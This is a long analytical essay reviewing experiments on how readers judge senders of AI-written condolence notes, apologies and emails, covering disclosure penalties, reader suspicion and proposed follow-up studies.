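According to the abstract, ChatGPT caused the steepest falls, but its fall in authenticity was 0.05 points larger than the florist's, and the two didn't differ significantly on either measure. Participants seem to have minded mostly that Roberta hadn't written the note herself. They still rated the ChatGPT version above the middle of the scale for respect, perhaps because Roberta had thought of Anna and sent flowers.

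The design probably exaggerates these drops. As Dorigoni and Giardino acknowledge, a researcher who reveals one fact and then repeats the question hints that the fact should matter. Respect also fell slightly when Roberta had written the note herself, so part of the drop in the other groups may come from asking twice.

Their follow-up added Google as a source and had only 40 participants. ChatGPT, Google and the florist all scored far below the friend on authenticity and respect, and didn't differ significantly from one another overall. I wouldn't rely on these results, because the paper has two problems. It describes the study once as everyone ranking all four sources and once as four separate groups. And the average authenticity scores it gives for the friend and for ChatGPT, 3.78 and 2.08, are identical to the ChatGPT group's before-and-after scores in the first study, which looks like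 a copying error.

Another limitation is that the note, like the Vanderbilt email, could have gone to almost anyone. The same words went to a new mother and to a dying woman, and they suited both because they contained nothing about Anna except her name. The main thing a recipient can value in such a general message is that a friend took the time to write it, so it isn't surprising that participants thought much less of the note once they knew the friend hadn't.

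### Replies that people rate above a volunteer's

Other experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 556 participants. They read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. In the third study, volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies.

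Participants who didn't know who had written each reply rated the AI's replies 0.83 points more compassionate than the volunteers' on a five-point scale, and on average preferred the AI's reply 74 percent of the time. When the replies carried accurate labels, the difference fell to 0.38 points and the preference to 62 percent. The AI's advantage was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

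The comparison is a little unfair to the volunteers, who were trained to talk with real callers by telephone but here wrote a single reply to an invented account. The people who judged the replies were onlookers rather than people being comforted.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a difficult situation in their own lives, then gave them a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI's replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but labelling a reply as AI made them feel less heard. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary of the results, people felt equally heard by either when the labels were true.

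Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people in which only the stated author of the replies differed. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the studies at Stanford with a newer model and 272 usable participants. The effect was small to medium in both, with a *d* of 0.34 in the original and 0.47 in the repeat. Both of Zhao's groups, including the one that thought an AI was replying, rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy.

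The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated replies that showed an understanding of their feelings almost the same whether the replies were labeled as human or AI. They preferred the human label when a reply claimed to share their feelings or to care about them. Most condolence letters consist largely of such claims.

Some participants preferred to wait for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's at once. According to Nautilus, Anat Perry, one of the researchers, said 40 percent would wait up to two years, which means that most people took the chatbot. Saying one would wait two years is also easier than doing it. It seems more telling that a few participants chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, because a chatbot could not have given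 them that however well it wrote.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) tested which source people prefer. In the first study, 152 adults imagined twenty misfortunes, including arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, and chose each time whether a human or an AI would reply. They chose a human 57 percent of the time, but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them. Because people saw an AI reply only after choosing one, they may have been inclined to like it.

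Undergraduates wrote the human replies in that study. In a later study, the researchers used better human replies, some from crisis volunteers, and the AI's lead fell to about 0.2 points. The earlier study's larger gap may be more relevant to condolences, since a friend writing to a widow is usually no better at it than an undergraduate.

### How both results can hold

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) describes these findings as "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate the AI's words higher, they rate any words lower if they think an AI produced them, and they go on preferring human empathy anyway. The first two effects roughly add up. In the study with the crisis volunteers,

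$$\underbrace{0.83}_{\text{lead from the text}} - \underbrace{0.45}_{\text{cost of the labels}} = \underbrace{0.38}_{\text{lead with labels}}$$

The 0.45 is the difference between the two measured leads. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the lead from the AI text and the penalty from the label roughly cancelled out. Rubin and colleagues used AI text throughout, so their results could show the penalty from the label but no lead from the text. Dorigoni and Giardino also kept the text the same, so they didn't test what the friend would have written without help.

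Learning that AI wrote a condolence note could matter much more when the note comes from a friend, so even a well-written one may not comfort a widow. Authenticity ratings fell by 1.7 points out of 5 when participants learned that ChatGPT had written Roberta's note. That figure can't be subtracted from the AI's lead in compassion, because it comes from a different question and a study design likely to produce large changes. But it suggests that people expect something from Roberta that they don't expect from a stranger on a website.

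### A chatbot's reply and a friend's note

A widow who tells a chatbot about her husband's death can get the kind words she wants without being misled about who wrote them. When her husband's old friend sends a card, she reads it partly to learn how the friend is taking the death and what he remembers. If she then finds out that he pasted in a chatbot's paragraph, which she could have gotten without him, she loses some of what she thought she had learned from the card.

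The AI in these experiments had also just read the sufferer's own account, so it could reflect the details back. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' raters gave it credit for this, since their measure of understanding included paraphrasing the experience and asking more about it. A friend who asks for "a condolence note for Helen, her husband died" gives the AI nothing to paraphrase. He will probably get something like Roberta's note, so AI-written condolence cards may lose most of the lead that AI replies have in the laboratory.

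One advantage of the friend's note is that a sentence such as "I miss him too" can be true when the friend signs it. The widow also learns that he thought of her and got in touch.

Rubin and colleagues found that, among participants who thought a person had replied, those who suspected the person had used AI rated the reply as less empathic and supportive. The suspicion may have lowered their ratings, which would be a warning to a friend who uses AI to write condolences, but a flat reply may also have made them suspect AI. Zhao's smaller repeat found no clear effect of such suspicions. In both studies the supposed writer was a stranger, who couldn't have offered memories of someone who had died.

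Nobody seems to have varied whether the message contains such a memory. Suppose the friend tells the AI that Helen's husband once drove forty miles to return a borrowed ladder, and the AI puts this into a decent paragraph. Helen may not care much who wrote the sentences, because only someone who knew her husband could have supplied the story. If that is right, an experiment that added a story like this to half the notes would find a much smaller penalty for AI in that half. If the penalty stayed the same, the authenticity view would have better support than it has now, because people would be objecting to the AI's wording even when the sender had supplied the memory.

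Readers seldom treat an obituary as proof of how much its writer grieved, and many families already leave the drafting to a funeral director. Readers want the date of the service and a recognisable account of the person. If a daughter gives an AI two pages of notes and corrects its draft, readers probably lose nothing. But if she gives it only a name and a list of relatives, it may describe a man who hadn't spoken to his grandchildren in ten years as a devoted grandfather, in a newspaper where people who knew him will see it. Such a mistake matters more than one in a private card, which embarrasses only the sender, because it may become part of the family's record of him.

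### Asking people who are grieving

None of these experiments was designed to recruit bereaved people. Anna was alive, the friend in Liu and colleagues' study was imaginary, and Wenger and colleagues' participants spent about a minute on a father's death before moving on to another misfortune. Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues used participants' own experiences, and some of those participants may have been bereaved, but the replies they received came from strangers or machines.

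Grief could change the results in either direction. A widow in the first week may barely take in the wording of forty cards and notice only who sent them. A year later she may take out the three or four that mentioned something specific and read them closely. A study would need to ask her more than once, because asking only once could give the wrong answer.

The trial would also need senders who knew the person who died. A hospice could run it with its own nurses and doctors, many of whom would otherwise send nothing. It might randomly assign some of them to carry on as usual, some to write unaided, and some to use an AI that asked what they remembered about the patient and drafted a letter from their answers. Half of the assisted letters could disclose that an AI had helped write them. Families would agree to answer questions about the support they had received, and the researchers would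 ask whether they had kept the letter, whether they had replied, and whether they wished they had never received it.

That last question matters because an average can hide a few families who were badly hurt. Rare harm is hard to rule out. If none of *n* families reports being hurt, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A hospice that sent 300 assisted letters without upsetting anyone could therefore say only that they hurt fewer than about one family in a hundred. If it went on to send 2,000 a year, that would still allow for twenty families a year who would rather have heard nothing.

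## Why AI help changes opinions of the sender, and how much help it takes

Participants thought much less of Roberta's note to Anna once they learned that ChatGPT had written it. If that reaction is only a prejudice against AI, it should fade as people get used to the technology, and someone who judges messages by their results could ignore it in the long run. But perhaps readers think less of such a note because they can learn less from it about the friend who sent it. Their reasoning would then be much like the reasoning the signalling argument supports, and getting used to AI wouldn't change it.

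### A black mark or weaker evidence

Khadpe and colleagues designed two experiments to tell these explanations apart. Both feature John, the friend who helps to plan a neighbourhood event. A label saying that AI helped with his apology might suggest that he is cold and calculating, or it might only make the apology weaker evidence that he is warm. Participants would rate the sender lower in either case, so earlier experiments with kind messages couldn't show which explanation was right.

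Unkind messages can distinguish between two explanations for why AI help changes opinions of the sender. If people think less of someone simply for using AI, John should also look worse when AI helps him write a message blaming the participant. If a message labeled as AI-assisted is weaker evidence of what the sender feels, he should look less cold, because the harsh words may not be entirely his.

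Khadpe and colleagues call the strength of a message as evidence of what its sender is like its *diagnosticity*. To measure it, they borrowed a method that the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston published in 1987. It combines each participant's two ratings, from 1 to 9, of how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. The signal-validity score for warmth is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rating for a warm person}}{\text{rating for a warm person} + \text{rating for a cold person}}$$

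A participant who answers 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one gives the message a score of 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75. If she answers 5 for both, the score is 0.5, and the message doesn't help her decide which sort of person John is. Two answers of 2 would also give 0.5, though they would mean she thinks hardly anyone writes like that.

The first experiment used this score and had 119 participants, about 30 for each version of the message. The second had 280 participants and added messages in which John thanked the participant or bragged about his own part. Its participants rated John himself on eight adjectives, such as "kind" and "trustworthy", and the researchers averaged these ratings into a warmth rating out of 7.

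| John's message | Signal-validity score, without and with the AI label | Warmth rating, without and with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 and 0.50 | 5.83 and 4.75 |
| Thanks | not tested | 5.59 and 4.76 |
| Blame | 0.39 and 0.50 | 4.08 and 4.22 |
| Brag | not tested | 4.08 and 4.31 |

AI help lowered John's rating a lot when he apologized or thanked someone (*d* of about 1.3 and 0.9, respectively, in the second experiment), but hardly changed it when he bragged or blamed someone.

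### What brags and blame can show

Khadpe and colleagues say in their summary that AI help makes a sender who blames someone appear less cold, but their figures don't establish this. The p-values were 0.21 for blame in the first experiment, and 0.57 for blame and 0.40 for brags in the second. The 0.21 is corrected for comparing every pair of groups. Without the correction it would be roughly 0.04, so there may be an effect, but the second experiment should have made it clearer and didn't. The rise for brags is a *d* of about 0.2, which an experiment with groups of about 35 people would usually fail to detect.

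The same figures are much better evidence against the black mark explanation. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the label might have lowered John's warmth by as much as 0.3 points after a brag or 0.4 after blame. It is very unlikely to have lowered it by close to the 0.83 points he lost after thanks or the 1.08 he lost after an apology. His rating could also have fallen further, since 4.08 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. So the penalty depends on what the message says, although nobody has shown that AI makes harsh words seem kinder.

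The effect may have disappeared for other reasons. Khadpe and colleagues asked the participants who saw a label why John had used AI, and 30 of the 145 reasons they counted concerned the sensitivity of the topic. Some readers may have disliked the use of AI but given John credit for trying to be tactful, and these reactions could have cancelled each other out. The eight adjectives also included "assertive" and "competitive", which counted against warmth, so John would have scored as warmer if he seemed too timid to complain without help.

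An earlier study by Hohenstein and Jung, which Khadpe and colleagues cite, gives the idea some independent support. It found that people who knew AI had helped to write messages held the sender less responsible when the conversation went badly. The researchers compared the AI to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

*U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, December 2026) reports University of Michigan research in which people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. This may be because readers think about motives, and far more people have a reason to fake gratitude or remorse than contempt. If someone sends an insult written by a chatbot, the recipient can still be fairly sure that the sender meant to insult her.

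Here too, people give weaker evidence less weight, but this explanation differs from the one Khadpe and colleagues propose. On their account, AI help should weaken cruel messages as evidence about the sender just as it weakens kind ones. If motives matter most, cruel messages should keep nearly all their force. The small changes after brags and blame fit either account. Which account is right matters to anyone who hopes that AI will soften quarrels, because a harsh message might do as much damage with AI help as without it, while the apology that follows would do less good.

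### Whether the discount is reasonable

Suppose a participant thinks at first that John is as likely to be cold as warm, and treats her two ratings as true probabilities. The signal-validity score is then the chance that he is warm, which is 75 percent after an apology without a label and 50 percent after one with it. Ruth, however, has known Pavel for years and is already 90 percent sure that he is a warm person. An apology with a score of 0.75 would raise that to

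$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25} \approx 96\%$$

and one with a score of 0.50 would leave it at 90 percent. The label would cost John 25 percentage points and Pavel only 6. A simple dislike of AI gives no such reason for the penalty to be smaller between people who know each other well, so an experiment with real friends and real strangers could help to decide between the explanations.

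The participants in the first experiment probably discounted the apology too heavily. John took the blame for changes that he had suggested and the meeting had criticised. A cold person would be less likely to do that, with or without AI, so the apology should still have counted as some evidence of warmth. Yet its score fell to exactly the level of a message that says nothing about him. Participants in the second experiment were more sensible, and labelled messages kept about 30 percent of their unlabelled effect. Without labels, participants rated John 1.75 points warmer when he apologised than when he blamed others, and with labels the gap was 0.53. The gap between thanks and brags shrank from 1.51 to 0.45.

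The wording of John's apology may have made the label hurt opinions of him more. The apology is a casual text message that begins "Hey!" and ends "I hope we're cool". Few people would need a chatbot to write that, so some participants may have found the label bizarre. The label might do less harm on a careful letter about a serious wrong, because readers can see why someone would want help with it.

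Participants rated John's competence at 4.70 out of 7 without the label and 4.09 with it, and the size of the drop didn't differ significantly between kind and unkind messages. This looks like a penalty for using AI, whether the message was kind or not. Getting help with a text message may be fair evidence that someone isn't much of a writer, but the rating also covered whether John was intelligent, successful and hard-working, and a label on one text message is very weak evidence about those traits.

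The reasons people gave for John's AI use are consistent with this. About half (73 of 145) were that he needed help finding the right words. Only nine were that he didn't care about the recipient. Another eleven were that he was lazy, which Khadpe and colleagues counted as a lack of competence, though being too lazy to write an apology could also seem uncaring. Most participants apparently thought he had the feeling but couldn't express it well.

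### Where readers seem to dislike the AI itself

Stories are a better test of prejudice against AI writing than apologies, because readers aren't usually trying to learn from a story whether its author cares about them. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments on creative writing, conducted with 27,000 participants from March 2023 to June 2024. Readers enjoyed identical text less and found it less authentic if they believed AI was involved. Changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, or presenting the work as a collaboration didn't reliably reduce this effect.

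That is hard to explain as people giving the text less weight as evidence of character. It may not be prejudice either, because people often admire a story partly as an achievement, just as they admire a climber more than a helicopter passenger who reaches the same summit. But it is a reason not to assume that the penalty will disappear once senders explain that they and the AI worked together.

Labelling plain information as AI-generated seems to matter less. In a German experiment described by Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, an "AI-generated" note on a short text about nutrition had little effect. However, only about 42 percent of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source. If the label had lowered ratings by half a standard deviation, but only among people who noticed it, the average would have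 fallen by only about 0.2 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. So the result doesn't show that readers don't care who wrote the health advice they follow.

People can also penalise a sender they wrongly suspect of using AI. *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023) reports on a Cornell experiment with suggested replies in a chat tool. People perceived each other more positively when they used the tool, but thought less of anyone they suspected of using it. The quality of the replies therefore doesn't explain the lower opinion.

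### From a tenth of the text to all of it

Most of these experiments compare AI help with no help, or with a label that mentions "parts" of a message. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of help. It used 18 texts, three for each of six purposes: to persuade, to keep up a relationship, to reflect on one's life, to describe something, to explore an idea and to imagine a story. Each of 261 Japanese readers judged the writers of four texts. The readers were then told what percentage of each text AI had supposedly "generated or edited", from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, saw those sentences highlighted, and judged the writers again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with light corrections by a researcher.

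In the 990 evaluations that Nakano and colleagues analysed, readers found the writer less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable as the AI's share of the text rose, and were less keen on further contact. The published coefficients appear to describe the effect of one standard deviation in the AI's share, which is about 32 percentage points. If so, ratings of trustworthiness fell by about 0.17 points on a seven-point scale for every tenth of the text written by AI, or 1.7 points from no AI to all AI. Competence fell by about 0.9 points over the same range. As in the study of Roberta's note, asking the same questions twice probably exaggerated the changes.

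The relationship texts were an email to a friend after a long silence, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital. AI help lowered ratings of the writer's caring and likability by about half a point more in these texts than in an encyclopedia entry, a news report and a set of instructions. It lowered competence ratings by about 0.3 points less. Nakano and colleagues describe this smaller drop as a boost to competence, but competence ratings for the relationship texts still fell on average.

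Readers mostly lost faith in whatever the text had been evidence of, and this is some of the best evidence for a discount. Of the 144 comments that questioned a writer's credibility or expertise, 76 were about texts that described something or explored an idea, and only 7 were about personal letters. Simple dislike of AI would not obviously explain why readers doubted an encyclopedia writer's knowledge but a friend's affection.

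This study gives no separate figure for apologies. The researchers classed its one apology letter as an attempt to persuade, along with a political speech and a comment on a news article, so its effect is mixed with theirs. One reader who learned that AI had contributed a tenth of the letter objected to anyone using AI for an apology "even just a little".

Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. Nakano and colleagues asked them, for example, how well they could tell whether they were dealing with an AI. For readers one standard deviation above the average on this measure, likability fell about a fifth less steeply as the AI's share grew. The penalty may therefore be partly prejudice, which will fade as more people use AI. But these readers rated their own knowledge, and enthusiasts may rate themselves highly. Readers who use AI may also know from experience how much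 thought a good request can take, which would mean they have better evidence about the sender rather than less prejudice. The kind of text mattered more than the reader's knowledge of AI, so even experts would probably mind AI more in a letter to a friend in hospital than in a set of instructions.

### A slope, a threshold or many thresholds

Averaged over all six kinds of text, trust in the writer appears to fall gradually as AI help increases. But Nakano and colleagues fitted only straight lines, which can't reveal a sudden drop. The line also seems to fit the personal letters badly. Extended back to letters with no AI, it implies that readers trusted the writer about a quarter of a point less after learning that a person had written every word. That seems wrong, since readers who commented on learning this were generally pleased. A sharp drop at the first few AI sentences could explain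 the poor fit, but so could a steeper slope for letters than for other texts.

The comments suggest that opinion changes gradually as the AI's share of the text grows. Of the 183 comments that called the AI use appropriate or unremarkable, 125 were about texts with an AI share below half. Of the 103 that complained of too little human effort, 77 were about texts with an AI share of half or more. That is 75 percent of the complaints, but six of the ten levels above zero were in that upper range, so an even spread would have put about 60 percent there. Many readers also complained when the share was only 30 or 40 percent.

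An average that falls smoothly can also hide sharp individual limits. Suppose ten readers each lower their opinion by 2 points once the AI's share passes a personal limit, and the limits are 5 percent, 15 percent and so on up to 95 percent. The average then falls by a steady 0.2 points for each additional tenth of the text that AI writes. To tell sharp limits from gradual declines, researchers would have to show the same reader the same letter with several different AI shares, but Nakano and colleagues' readers each saw four different texts. This matters to a sender because Ruth is one reader, and the average is little help in predicting her limit.

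Lee reports a different kind of gradual effect in Cao and Li's experiments, where messages seemed less sincere as the signs of AI became clearer. Besides their study of apologies, Cao and Li had 561 people judge a thank-you letter to a teacher that had clear, ambiguous or no signs of AI. The signs accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how sincere people found the apology, and 9 percent for the thank-you letter. These experiments varied how sure readers could be that AI was involved, not how much it had done. Someone who sees an ambiguous sign may think it only half likely that AI wrote the entire message.

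Cardon and Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time American professionals about AI-assisted workplace messages, such as a manager's congratulations. According to PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, people generally accepted minor edits but found managers who relied heavily on AI less sincere, less caring and less confident. They didn't rate the messages as less effective. However, the survey leaves a wide gap between minor edits and heavy reliance, where most real use falls.

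The percentage of AI text may be the wrong measure. A translator changes every sentence of Pavel's apology but adds nothing to what he meant, which helps to explain why light help did no harm in the multilingual workplace that Glikson and Asscher studied. If a chatbot adds "I lay awake all night thinking about you" to make an apology of twenty sentences, the AI's share is only 5 percent, but that sentence might be a lie about exactly what Ruth wants to know. Nakano and colleagues' phrase "generated or edited" covers both cases, and they chose the highlighted sentences at random, so a reader who saw 30 percent highlighted could imagine almost any split of the work between sender and AI.

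Writers themselves notice a difference between kinds of AI help. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), participants replied to vaccine-sceptical posts, either alone or with AI. Those who had AI help rated their replies as more effective and their tone as less authentically their own. But only those who used the AI without guidance felt that the reply reflected their genuine thoughts significantly less than people who wrote alone did. The average scores were 5.91 without guidance, 6.24 with guidance and 6.35 for people who wrote alone. Readers can't directly see whether a message reflects the sender's thoughts, but they might trust a sender who could tell them that the thoughts were his and the AI only helped with the tone.

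### Separating effort, feeling and skill

A reader who thinks less of John may believe that he made little effort, that he wasn't very sorry, or that he can't write well. The experiments so far can't separate these explanations, because readers learned only that AI had helped, which is consistent with all three. The open-ended answers about John suggest that readers doubted his writing skill. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and these readers were asked why he had used AI, not why they thought less of him.

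An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that John spent an hour on the apology with the AI, and others that he spent a minute. If people judge him for lack of effort, hearing that he spent an hour should restore most of his warmth rating, and hearing that he wrote the apology in a minute without AI should lower it nearly as much as the AI label does. To test the role of skill, the researchers could tell half the participants that John is a novelist. Those participants wouldn't take the label as a sign that he can't write, so his competence rating shouldn't fall. His warmth rating might fall even further, though, because a novelist doesn't need a chatbot's help with an apology and may have used one because he didn't care enough to write it himself.

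Doubts about John's feelings should depend on what he stands to gain. Participants could learn that he is about to ask them for a loan, or that he is moving abroad and will never need anything from them again. If they worry that he is faking remorse, the AI label should lower their opinion of him more when he wants the money. The motive shouldn't affect what they think of his writing. Other participants would learn that a friend had helped John instead of an AI. If participants still judged him more harshly for using AI when the time, motive and skill were the same, the difference would be a good measure of prejudice.

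This would take only about 800 people, with 200 in each of four groups (with and without the label, an hour and a minute). If an hour's work cuts the penalty from 0.8 standard deviations to 0.4, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. By varying John's profession and motive at random among the same 800 people, they could test all three explanations at once. The comparison with a human helper would need more people.

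## Whether recipients notice, and what disclosure costs

The readers who thought less of John knew that AI had helped him, because the researchers told them. Ruth gets Pavel's apology with no label, so she judges him by how she assumes he wrote it. If she assumes he wrote it himself, the disclosure penalty affects him only if he admits using AI or she finds out.

### One email and four groups of readers

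In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar tested what recipients assume. They recruited 647 American adults for a study of "social perceptions" and didn't mention AI. Each participant imagined getting an email of about 230 words from someone called Alex. The email was a close friend's thank-you note, a stranger's application to be a nanny or a data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails, with minimal editing.

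The researchers then told three of the four groups something about how Alex had produced the email, and told the fourth nothing. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score where 0 is the average for that email and a difference of 1 is about the usual spread of answers.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
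|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot might have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Participants who knew that a chatbot had written the email thought less of Alex than those who knew that Alex had written it, with a *d* of 1.69, about twice the conventional benchmark for a large effect. But participants who knew nothing about the email's origin, like most people who open an email, thought as well of Alex as those who knew that Alex had written it all.

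Zhu and Molnar used the third group to estimate how suspicious readers become when someone raises the possibility of AI. They assumed that an unsure reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions that sure readers form, where *p* is the chance the reader gives to AI:

$$I_{\text{unsure}} = (1-p)\,I_{\text{human}} + p\,I_{\text{AI}}$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{I_{\text{human}} - I_{\text{unsure}}}{I_{\text{human}} - I_{\text{AI}}} = \frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.39 + 0.94} \approx 0.2$$

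Even after reading that a chatbot might have written the whole email, participants judged Alex as if the chance of that were about one in five. The implied chance ranged from 14 percent for the data analyst's cover letter to 24 percent for the nanny's application. For participants who had no information, the same calculation gives about zero, or at most 6 percent within the published margin of error.

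The one-in-five figure may not reflect what these readers believed. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend can seem worse than being fooled by one, so a reader might think it quite likely that Alex used AI and still give him or her the benefit of the doubt. People may also prefer to believe that their friends write their own thank-you notes.

### Whether readers are naive

Zhu and Molnar call recipients "blissfully ignorant", partly because 46 percent of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. This is a bit unfair to the readers, because participants had used AI this way on an average of 2.25 of the 14 days, and presumably sent many unaided messages on those days too. A reader who assumed every message was written without AI would usually have been right. However, a long, polished email is more likely than a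 quick text to involve AI, and readers with no information apparently didn't allow for that either.

Participants guessed that 42 percent of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message. That may have been too high, since AP-NORC's survey the following summer found that 34 percent of adults had ever used AI to write emails. Zhu and Molnar consider the guess an underestimate because it is lower than the 46 percent in their own sample, but people who take online surveys for money probably use AI more than most. Participants thought that only 34 percent of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used a chatbot for messages. If people expect less AI use from those they know well, they will be least suspicious of the people most likely to send them apologies and condolences.

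Some readers believe a person wrote a text alone even after being told that AI wrote or helped write it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) told participants who had written a short text and then asked them who wrote it. Only 4 percent answered wrongly when told a person had written it alone, compared with 22 percent when told AI had written it alone and 18 percent when told AI had assisted a person. Most of those who erred in the two AI groups credited a human alone, so about one in six people in each group missed or rejected the disclosure. They may have been skimming, as most readers of the labelled nutrition text in the German experiment seem to have done.

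Some people can recognise AI text. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, a researcher named Dugan says the people who are good at it use AI often and have had a lot of practice at detection. In Pursuit's *Don't let AI give your eulogy*, a university writer recalls a speech where, by about the third paragraph, everyone felt that AI was involved, though a person may have written it and it was just dull. Such anecdotes are a poor guide to how often people notice, because people can't report the AI-written speeches they mistook for the speaker's own.

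Recipients of private messages have less evidence than the Illinois professors, who could compare nearly a hundred apologies. Ruth has only Pavel's. She might notice that it doesn't sound like him, but people often write more formally when they apologise, so he could still have written it himself.

### Seven months later

Zhu and Molnar ran a second experiment seven months after the first, with 654 other American adults, to see whether people had become more sceptical. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that the new material included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, a social media post about a summer internship and a dating profile. As in the first experiment, participants thought much less of senders they knew had used AI, while those not told who or what wrote the text formed impressions as good as if a person had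 written it.

This time the researchers also asked how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's real feelings. Participants gave lower ratings on all three when they knew a chatbot had written the text. Those who weren't told who wrote it assumed as much mental effort as those who knew a person had. Doubts about mental effort and feelings statistically accounted for the whole penalty. This fits the view that people think less of AI users because the message is weaker evidence about them. However, the same participants gave all the ratings, and someone who disliked the sender merely for using AI might well have rated the effort lower too.

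The researchers were most surprised that people who often use AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day penalised a sender slightly less when they knew the sender had used it. When they didn't know, they assumed a human author, just as non-users did. This is compatible with Dugan's remark about frequent users, because being able to recognise AI text doesn't help a reader who never thinks to check.

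Seven months is a short time for habits to change, and the second experiment used different messages, so a small rise in suspicion could have gone unnoticed. Both experiments are also at least a year and a half old. They are good evidence that two years of publicity about ChatGPT hadn't made people suspicious of ordinary messages, but weaker evidence about how people read messages now.

### How suspicion spreads to other messages

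Cao and Li's experiments with apologies and thank-you letters, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, suggest that people become suspicious easily. As Lee describes the procedure, the participants, mostly Chinese students aged 18 to 24, then read a second message with no sign of AI. Some had beforehand watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. These participants were more suspicious of the second message, and their suspicion made it seem less sincere. In the thank-you experiment, it also made them less inclined to return the gratitude.

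Cao and Li call this a "sequential replicant effect". The name comes from three earlier experiments with Airbnb profiles by Jakesch and colleagues (2019). People mistrusted hosts whose profiles seemed to be AI-written, but only when they thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect, and Cao and Li extended the idea to the next message a person reads.

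The link between suspicion and sincerity is less certain than the effect of the video, because a participant who found the second message a little flat might have concluded that AI wrote it. And because the video mentioned AI in general, its effect doesn't show that one friend's AI-written apology makes people doubt the next friend's. The setting probably mattered too, since participants were playing teachers. Molnar told Dolan that teachers now have to look out for AI as part of the job, while people outside universities hardly think about it.

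Zhu and Molnar's results support this. Their participants thought less of Alex when told that AI might have been used than when told nothing about it (*d* = 0.51), although neither group knew who had written the email. A reminder just before the message seems to be enough to make people suspicious. The effect can't last very long, though, since everyone in that experiment had presumably seen plenty of news about AI before November 2024, and those who got no reminder weren't suspicious at all.

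If people did start to have that suspicion, they would rate honest writers lower. On Zhu and Molnar's scale, someone who had written every word would score 0.13 with a reader who thought there was a one-in-five chance of AI use, compared with 0.39 with a reader who knew the truth. Someone who had secretly used a chatbot would also score 0.13. That is still more than a point above the −0.94 of a sender who admits using AI, so general suspicion would not make admitting it worthwhile.

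### What it costs to tell

Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared disclosing AI use with having it exposed by someone else, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. According to Lee's summary, trust fell when someone disclosed using AI at work, and fell most when participants learned of it from somebody else.

According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when Schilke and Reimann used disclosures saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. Schilke explains that people may earn some trust by being open, but lose more because of what they reveal. The drops may not have been equally large, though, and most of the tasks were ones that someone was paid or graded to do. A client who learns that an analyst used AI may wonder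 what the fee was for, but Ruth wouldn't ask that about Pavel's apology.

Sahebi and colleagues, at Macquarie University in Australia, wanted to know whether readers think that senders should disclose AI. Their 547 participants each read a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, sent by someone called JT, and then learned how JT had written it. These are their average ratings of JT's trustworthiness, out of 7:

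| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT, with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone, with no oversight by JT | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Participants then rated the general importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. When asked how they would view a text if they saw that its writer had used AI to help, they answered 4.17 on average, where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively. Sahebi and colleagues call this a "disclosure paradox" because people want senders to disclose AI use but hold it against them when they do, despite expecting not to.

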